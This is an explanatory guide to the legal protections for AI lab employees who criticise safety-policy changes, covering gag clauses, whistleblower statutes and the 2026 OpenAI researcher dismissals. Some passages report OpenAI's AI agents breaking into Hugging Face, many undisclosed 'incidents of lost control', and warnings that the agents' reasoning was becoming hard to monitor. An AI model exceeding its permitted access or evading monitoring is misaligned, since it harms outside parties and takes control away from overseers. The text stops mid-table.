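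Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI's letter was legally binding without a new signed agreement, and he pointed out that it did not mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this did not rule out excluding someone for criticising the company. In July 2024, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees, which is stronger than promising not to enforce them, and that it had updated its documents.

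### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026, Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over Google's military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it had no exemption for protected disclosures. He had formally complained about it in September, but nothing had changed (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*).

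Other staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had removed the post-employment part from the terms it offers new recruits.

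The change did not apply to existing contracts, and even new recruits still may not disparage Google while they work there. A DeepMind research scientist who wrote a newspaper article criticising a revision of the company's Frontier Safety Framework could therefore still be in breach of contract.

Staff told the Washington Post that they wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, according to NDTV. An assurance is less secure than an amendment, because a later executive can withdraw it. In England, someone who relied on the assurance and criticised Google would have a good defence if Google sued, since courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to use its rights. But unless the contract is amended, Google might be able to give reasonable notice and enforce the clause against later criticism.

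Google has not announced an amendment. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that the company was looking to amend the contracts retroactively, which she attributed to Liguori's campaign. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this, so an employee cannot safely rely on it until she has a signed change to her own agreement.

Google says it encourages open dialogue about safety and has internal channels for concerns. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) supports the staff's demand for a formal change, but rightly cautions that an employee who criticises her employer is not automatically impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a lawful decision. This is a good reason to protect trade secrets and read her criticism sceptically, but a weak reason to ban her opinions for life, because Google can answer them in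 public.

Some DeepMind staff are also bound by non-compete clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that keep people out of the industry for up to a year after they leave. A threat to resign is less believable from someone who would have to wait that long to work for a rival. An engineer in San Francisco can make the threat more believably, because California voids nearly all non-compete clauses.

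### Which clauses the law overrides

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies even if the contract doesn't mention the exemption, as in Kirsch's case. The rest of the term remains in force, so criticism that isn't a protected disclosure may still breach it.

In the United States, the SEC's rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC under this rule. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exemption for reports to the SEC, required the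 company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower rewards (Warren and Trahan (2024)).

Warren and Trahan also asked which document would prevail if OpenAI's handbook allowed a report that an employment agreement forbade. An employee can ask her own company the same question and request a written answer.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB held that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering 11 workers severance pay if they agreed not to disparage it or disclose the agreement's terms. The NLRB reasoned that such a broad severance agreement could deter workers from using their section 7 rights. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2024 on narrower grounds. The decision does not protect supervisors or managers, and the NLRB's new majority may overturn it.

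California forbids employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. An exit agreement that restricts what a departing employee can say about the workplace must state that she may still discuss such acts. The employer must tell her that she can consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so, a requirement that OpenAI's seven-day deadline might just have met. SB 53 also bars AI developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

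None of these laws clearly protects the engineer if she writes in a blog post that her employer was wrong to delete its commitment. The deletion was lawful, the post is not a report to a regulator, and the NLRB's decision would help her only if she was acting with colleagues over their working conditions. She needs a contract that either has no non-disparagement clause or exempts what she wants to say.

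### Why an unenforceable clause still deters people

One DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". An employee can find out for certain only by speaking and waiting to see whether the company sues. Even if she won, she might have to pay a lawyer for months, and future employers might hear about the dispute.

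OpenAI's agreement shows how hard it can be to judge the risk. A reader commenting on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that the agreement was unenforceable under general contract principles, because new terms need something in return and OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned. The reader added that a lifetime ban on criticism is not a normal part of a release of claims. The argument is plausible, but the reader had not seen the contracts, and few people would stake millions of dollars on it within seven days.

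The evidence about non-compete clauses is better. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) compared US states that enforce them with states that don't. Workers who had signed one cited it as a reason for turning down a rival's offer about as often in both groups of states. The SEC also treats the wording itself as harmful. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had stopped from contacting it.

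The clause has limits as a deterrent. Some DeepMind staff learned of it only after Liguori's interview, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. Liguori and Kirsch knew about it and spoke anyway. It probably has the most effect on staff who are already thinking of speaking out and read their contracts first. Kirsch says colleagues are afraid to speak out about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts, according to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

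### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentioned earlier published their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

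1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

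Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI dropped its clauses, and Google has dropped part of its own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does offer a non-disparagement clause, the clause must leave people free to disclose that it exists. But the board can revise this promise like any other part of the policy, so an employee who values it should ask Anthropic to copy it into her contract.

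The second principle has been partly met. Anthropic and OpenAI accept anonymous reports, and SB 53 requires large developers to accept them from covered employees. No leading developer appears to have promised a channel that also reaches an independent organisation. The third principle is harder to verify because it concerns a company's culture as well as its documents.

No leading developer is known to have adopted the fourth principle. The signers accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with an anonymous process once one exists that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until then, they wanted staff to stay free to go to the public. Even with such a process, a company would have to let individual employees judge when the process had failed, and one mistaken disclosure could help someone steal or misuse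 a model. Managers might also stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. A right to criticise a published policy avoids most of this risk, since the old and new texts are already public.

### Precedents for terms that give staff a say

A right French journalists have had since 1935 closely fits the sample case. If a publication's character or outlook changes markedly, journalists can resign and collect severance pay as though they had been dismissed, provided they show that the change harms their honour, reputation or moral interests. The publisher keeps control of its editorial line but must pay those who leave on these grounds at least one month's salary for each year of service, up to 15 months.

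Senior executives in the United States often negotiate something similar, known as resignation for "good reason". If the company cuts an executive's pay, reduces her duties or moves her office, she can leave with severance and sometimes receive shares early. She usually has to give written notice within 90 days of the change and allow the company 30 days to reverse it. An engineer could ask for a similar clause that applies if the company deletes a named safety commitment. The company would then also have a reason to reconsider during the 30 days.

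The best-known conscience clauses are in medicine. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, people may refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in an abortion, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), two midwives who coordinated a labour ward argued that this also let them refuse to supervise colleagues carrying out abortions. The UK Supreme Court held that the right covered only hands-on participation.

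The same problem would arise at an AI developer. Hundreds of people contribute to a training run, including those who maintain the computers and clean the data. The right to refuse work that the DeepMind union demands would need wording that specifies which of them could use it.

### A sample clause

The engineer could propose the following term, with the old commitment copied into a schedule at the end of her contract:

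> If the Company removes or weakens the commitment in Schedule 1, it will give the Employee written reasons at least 30 days before the change takes effect. From the date of that notice, the Employee may:
>
> (a) criticise the change in public without revealing trade secrets;
>
> (b) refuse to work directly on any training run that the commitment would have stopped; and
>
> (c) resign, up to 90 days after the change takes effect, and receive six months' salary while keeping all vested equity.

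The company could avoid this clause in several ways, most of which resemble things that AI developers have done or that happen in ordinary employment disputes.

| What the company could do | What to add |
|---|---|
| Narrow a definition and leave the commitment's wording alone | Copy the definitions into Schedule 1 and count changes to them |
| Move the commitment to a document that it can revise more easily | Treat the move as a removal |
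| Keep the commitment and ignore it | Apply (a) to (c) to a breach as well |
| Dismiss her before she resigns | Pay the same amount if it dismisses her without misconduct after giving notice |
| Let her keep her shares but stop her from selling them | Guarantee her the same chances to sell as other shareholders |
| Withhold the money until she signs a new non-disparagement clause | Forbid any new limit on speech as a condition of payment |

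Part (b) is harder to fix because its protection starts only when a model crosses the danger threshold, and the company runs the tests that would show this. It could postpone the tests or interpret an unclear result in its own favour. The engineer could ask for a right to refuse whenever she reasonably believes that a model has crossed the threshold, but the company would worry that staff might use this to avoid unpopular projects. A compromise would be to let her refuse for a few weeks while an outside evaluator decides whether the model has crossed it.

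### What an employer would say against it

A large developer could afford the salary payments. If 100 engineers earning $400,000 a year resigned under the clause, the payments would total $20 million. Losing all 100 in the same quarter would do much more damage, and the clause would pay them to leave just when the company had decided it needed to move faster. Some would have left for a rival anyway. The company could reduce this problem by excluding anyone who had already accepted another job, or by ending the payments when a departing engineer starts one.

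A company also needs to correct its policy as the science improves, so the clause should cover only one or two named commitments. Staff and managers will still disagree about whether a technical edit weakens a commitment, and the contract should name someone independent to settle these disputes quickly.

The most serious objection is that companies would promise less. If deleting a clear commitment cost money, lawyers would advise publishing vague ones, and the public would lose a standard for judging the company. A company might also keep an obsolete commitment on paper while quietly working around it. The addition about breaches would discourage this, but only if staff could find out that it was happening. On the other hand, staff have little reason to join or stay because of a commitment that a company will publish only if it can delete it for free.

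Notice and freedom to speak would cost an employer much less than severance, so the engineer should ask for those first. She has the most leverage before she accepts the job, especially if she has a rival offer. The scientist in London could ask for the same terms when he is due for promotion, or through a union. The model rater would need the developer to require these terms in its agreement with her staffing firm.

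## Reporting to regulators, outside evaluators and the public

An employer generally cannot use a contract to stop staff from making reports protected by whistleblower laws. Most of these laws cover reports that someone has broken the law or put people in danger, and a company that openly deletes a safety commitment may have done neither. If the engineer in San Francisco only tells California's Attorney General in writing that the deletion was wrong, she will probably have no protection. To be protected, she needs to report a fact that makes the company's conduct unlawful or shows a specific danger.

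### Facts that would make a revision reportable

A missing justification is the easiest fact to establish. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to explain a "material modification" of its safety framework, but the law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025). Deleting a commitment to stop training would almost certainly be material, but a company could dispute whether narrowing a definition is. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a paragraph about competitors may be enough.

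A false statement about safety can also break the law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban on misleading statements about managing risk could apply to claims about a voluntary policy, because it is not limited to the compliance framework. For example, a company might announce that deleting a passage from its policy changes nothing in practice when it has already scheduled a training run that the passage would have stopped.

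The same deception could mislead investors. If executives sell shares by citing a commitment they have secretly decided to drop, an employee can report a possible securities violation to the SEC. If the company tells investors about the deletion before they buy, it has not deceived them on that point. The Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee who reports to the SEC in writing before her employer retaliates, and the SEC can pay her 10% to 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect someone who has reported only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly registered shares.

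If there was no violation, the engineer has to show a specific danger that the deleted safeguard had contained, rather than offer an opinion that the company is less safe now. For example, a regulator could investigate a report that a model in training has passed a test for weapons design and that its weights sit on a network the security team considers easy to break into.

### What each law covers

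| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 |
| SB 53's whistleblower sections | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
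| New York Labor Law section 740 | In force | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific public danger |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force | Workers, including agency workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, cover-ups |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act |
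| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Bill before Congress | Employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, poor responses to a substantial danger |

### California

Section 1102.5 still protects an employee outside SB 53's narrow group of "covered employees" if she has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of law and tells a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. A software engineer with no safety duties could therefore report a missing justification. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This helps employees whose evidence includes a published policy.

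Covered employees can also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law, but the danger must meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count, and neither would a cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so this provision would be hard to use against a Pentagon contract.

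San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the law's narrow definition of a covered employee to amendments in early September 2025. Earlier drafts had included contractors and board members. Few people qualify, as the article says, but those who do can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The article overstates the law's limits by suggesting that it generally protects them only after harm has occurred. The injuries and deaths it mentions are part of the definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines who is a covered employee.

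The remedies are better than the coverage. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

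Section 1107.1 (FindLaw, 2026) also lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. She can recover her legal fees if she wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

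A protected report may still achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that the Attorney General had a clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, suggests that he has more room to act. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state relied on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets it act against dangers to the community.

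The state also says that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI responds that it has been transparent about the problem and that every major developer faces it. No court has ruled on the claims. If they succeed, staff who know that a public safety statement is false will have a second reason to think they are reporting a violation of law.

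### New York and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to existing state law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law is broader than SB 53 because it has no threshold of 50 victims and covers individual contractors. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. Once the RAISE Act is in force, staff will also be able to report violations of it under section 740. But the engineer works in California and would have trouble relying on New York law.

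The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people across the country who report to a regulator, the Justice Department, a member of Congress or someone at the company with power to act. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the company could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

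For an employee who objects to a revision, the bill's most important provision covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. She could argue that deleting a safeguard was such a failure. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the phrase, because she would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. They also note that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. A company's failure to publish a justification required by SB 53 would therefore not count unless it was also part of a failure to deal with a danger.

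Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators working on a different federal bill had discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If Congress displaced SB 53's duties, breaking them would no longer be a violation that Californians could report.

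### Britain

The scientist in London has wider protection than the engineer in one respect, since British law covers danger to the health or safety of any individual. He must reasonably believe that his information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. He doesn't need to have worked for his employer for a minimum period. If his employer dismisses him mainly because of the report, the dismissal is automatically unfair.

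A small chance of a very large catastrophe may be hard to fit within the statute, which covers people who are being endangered or are "likely to be". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal duties, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A scientist who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster could argue that exposing people to that risk already endangers them. His case would be easier if he could point to a present hazard, such as a security hole that would let thieves copy the model's weights today.

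He can also report a breach of foreign law, because the British statute applies regardless of which country's law was breached. The failure to publish a justification in California could therefore support a protected disclosure in London. He has to give information and not just an accusation. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal said a disclosure needs enough factual content and specificity to show the kind of wrongdoing alleged.

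Employees in Britain can most easily report a concern to their employer. They can also report to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons" if they reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that what they say is substantially true. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, but Britain has no general regulator for frontier AI. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for any matter within another listed body's remit.

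### The European Union

A colleague employed in Paris or Dublin could use the national law that implements the EU's Whistleblower Directive. That law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". She can report to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office, without telling her employer first. The authority must normally give feedback within three months. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, her employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

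The Directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. This could help an employee who reports a revision that keeps the required headings but removes the safeguards under them. The developer would answer that it reduces the same risk in another way, and the AI Act gives it considerable freedom to choose how. Some countries go further. French law also protects people who report a threat to the public interest, so a French employee may not need to show a breach.

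### Choosing whom to tell

The audiences below are listed in order of how well the law protects a California employee who reports to them, from most to least. In Britain, the first two switch places because the legal requirements for protection are easiest to meet when someone reports to their employer.

| Audience | California | Britain | EU, for breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Protected for violations of law; covered employees can also report catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected if the body is on the official list | Protected |
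| Manager or board | Protected if the recipient has authority over the employee or can correct the problem | Protected | Protected through the company's reporting channel |
| Outside evaluator | No express protection | Protected if the company's own procedure authorises it; otherwise treated much like the press | Protected if the evaluator runs the company's channel |
| Journalist | No express protection | Only under strict conditions | Only after official reporting fails, or in urgent cases |
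| General public | No express protection | The same conditions, which are harder to meet | The same conditions as for a journalist |

Under the British conditions, the scientist must not act for personal gain. He must usually have raised the matter with his employer or a listed body first, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. Disclosing it more widely must also be reasonable, which a tribunal judges partly by whom he told. He could more easily justify speaking to one experienced reporter, who can check the facts and leave out dangerous details, than posting the same material online.

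Public warnings can have more effect than a confidential report. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI staff had drawn. But Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had less to fear from an employer than an employee who wants to keep their job.

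### Testing a report on the sample case

Suppose the engineer sends this to the Attorney General:

> From 3 to 10 March, the company trained a model that had crossed its danger threshold without the required security in place. The company had committed to stop in its SB 53 framework, but deleted that commitment on 10 March. I saw the test result on 2 March and can identify the others who received it.

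This would probably qualify. It gives dates, facts and a legal duty, and the later deletion does not excuse an earlier breach. She would be protected even as an ordinary employee, provided she has reasonable cause for what she says.

If the commitment appeared only in the company's voluntary policy, that week of continued training would not by itself violate SB 53. The employee would also have to report that the company publicly claimed to be following the policy that week, or that the continued training created a catastrophic danger. Without that week of training, she could report only that the company deleted the commitment with proper approval and published its reason. No model would have crossed the threshold, so her report would probably fail.

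The scientist could send the same facts to his manager, adding that he believes the company broke California law. If the company ignored him, he would have a better case for approaching an MP or a journalist. The model rater would first have to establish which employer is legally responsible for retaliation against her.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The best-known dispute over contact with an outside evaluator began with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, with Tomek Korbak as their main technical contact at the company. Their report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the attack, and on 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

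OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement of 9 October (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), it also said it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what they had described. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

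The researchers gave a different account, and each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his belief that the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
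- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and, according to Scripps News, the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work and said she could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. The letter adds that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

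Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In their letter, they denied being the source of a press report about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. According to Engadget, they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, some of OpenAI's leaders knew about at least part of the contact. But permission to talk to an organisation may not cover sharing every document, and the public cannot check what those leaders approved.

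### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three asked OpenAI to embed outside assessors, keep its models monitorable, and preserve open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz highlights a further request, that OpenAI clearly state how employees may work with such organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

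OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It added publicly that many of its researchers already worked productively with safety organisations. It did not publish the rules the three had asked for. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have endorsed such broad aims whether or not it meant to act on them. A written rule would have been better evidence of its intentions, because staff could have checked whether OpenAI followed it.

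Members of Congress also responded to the dismissals. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

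The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

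Apollo's terms with OpenAI show that an employee can't rely much on an embedded assessor to take her objection outside the company. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

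### What the case leaves open

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke, or what the further breach of trust was. It is also unknown whether the company had warned them or how it treated colleagues who did similar things. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, such as the privacy of the people involved or the sensitivity of the information. But without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether it punished serious misconduct, used a minor breach as a pretext, or applied a rule that its staff had understood differently.

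The case matters to staff who object to a revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although it does not involve one, because they may want to ask the same evaluators whether the new text is weaker. California's whistleblower laws would not clearly protect that conversation, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Korbak's internal warnings would be easier to protect if he had reported a violation of law or a danger that meets SB 53's threshold. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

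Staff who work with evaluators can reduce this risk by settling the limits before they share anything. An email to a manager could ask:

- Which people at the evaluator may I speak to, and about which project?
- Which documents and test results may I share, and who approves anything else?
- May I give my own opinion if it differs from the company's?
- If I learn something outside the project that worries me, whom may I tell?

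If the answer comes in a meeting, the employee can confirm it by email the same day. She should ask again when her project or manager changes, since the old permission may not cover the new work. Evaluators can put these terms in their agreements with the company. In Britain, if a written procedure authorises staff to raise concerns with an evaluator, the law treats a report made under it as a report to the employer.

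Evaluators' own staff may need protection too. If a METR researcher discovers that a developer has misreported her results, SB 53 does not protect her from retaliation by the developer, because she works for METR. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

### Reporting without giving away secrets

AI companies have good reasons to control what information leaves the company. A thief could use a description of weak security to steal a model's weights, and a detailed test result might help someone build a weapon. Internal records can also contain customers' data or another company's secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that extending whistleblower protection to too many people would increase the number who might use it unfairly. SB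 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

These reasons justify limiting what an employee reveals and to whom, but not hiding a violation from a regulator. Federal trade secret law gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists, and it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. She should ask an independent lawyer whether it covers her report before she attaches any documents.

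An employee reporting to the Attorney General often doesn't need to attach documents. She can say that a test result exists, when the company produced it and who holds it, and let investigators demand the original. California served OpenAI with a subpoena seven weeks before suing it. Copying files in bulk or searching systems she has no work reason to use would put her job at risk, because the company could dismiss her for that conduct even if her report was protected.

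SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law does not guarantee confidentiality or anonymity to people who report to the authorities. An employee who wants to stay unknown can make first contact through a lawyer, and should leave out details that only a few people could have known.

An employee who goes to a journalist or the public is safest using material the company has already published. She can show the old commitment beside the new text, explain what the removed sentence required and suggest questions for the company. This reveals no secrets, although a non-disparagement clause may still apply. If her complaint is about the deletion itself, she may not need any other material.

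## Protection for at-will staff, contractors and others without job guarantees

The engineer in San Francisco is employed at will, so her employer can dismiss her for any reason that isn't specifically prohibited. Fewer of these prohibitions protect the model rater, because the developer can end her assignment without dismissing anyone. The scientist in London will soon gain a broader right, because Britain is reducing the length of service he needs to claim unfair dismissal.

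### The exceptions to at-will employment

Besides section 7 and the whistleblower rules in section 1102.5 and SB 53, a few other statutes limit at-will employers. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In *Gay Law Students v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes campaigning for a cause. An engineer dismissed for urging legislators to make the deleted commitment compulsory might be able to use this law, but one who only told her managers that the deletion was wrong probably could not.

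Discrimination law has helped some Google protesters. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from punishing staff who oppose discrimination at work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) describes a suit by former employees who protested in 2024 against Google's business with Israel and the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. A federal judge in California let the Title VII claim continue but dismissed the claims under state law, although HR Dive reports that she dismissed only some of them.

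A similar case in New York involves Skaf, a former Google employee who had argued since 2021 that Project Nimbus conflicted with the company's AI Principles. She also complained to Google about ethnic harassment, and says it then abandoned talks about transferring her to a better post. In July 2026 a judge let part of her suit proceed and dismissed the rest, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). Title VII covers complaints about discrimination, so it would not help someone who complained only that a company had broken its AI policy.

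### Dismissal against public policy

California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, even if no statute gives them a right to sue. The leading case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Gordon Tameny said the oil company dismissed him after 15 years for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for damages beyond lost wages, including punitive damages.

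Later decisions require that the policy come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation, that it benefit the public and not just the employee, and that it be well established at the time of the dismissal. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector at an aircraft parts maker said he was fired for objecting when the company shipped parts that had failed inspection. The court accepted federal air safety regulations as the source of the policy.

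An engineer who refused to approve a model that had failed a safety test would be in a similar position if the law required the test. AI developers have few such legal duties, and many of them come from the company's own SB 53 framework. If she refused to skip a test that the framework required, or to write a false statement about it, she could cite SB 53. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation of law. But she would have no such legal duty to cite if the company had properly deleted the test from its framework, or if the commitment had appeared only in a voluntary policy.

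### Which laws cover whom

The table assumes that each person works where the law applies. The EU column concerns reports of breaches of the AI Act.

| Group | Section 7 | SB 53 | California section 1102.5 | UK whistleblowing law | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
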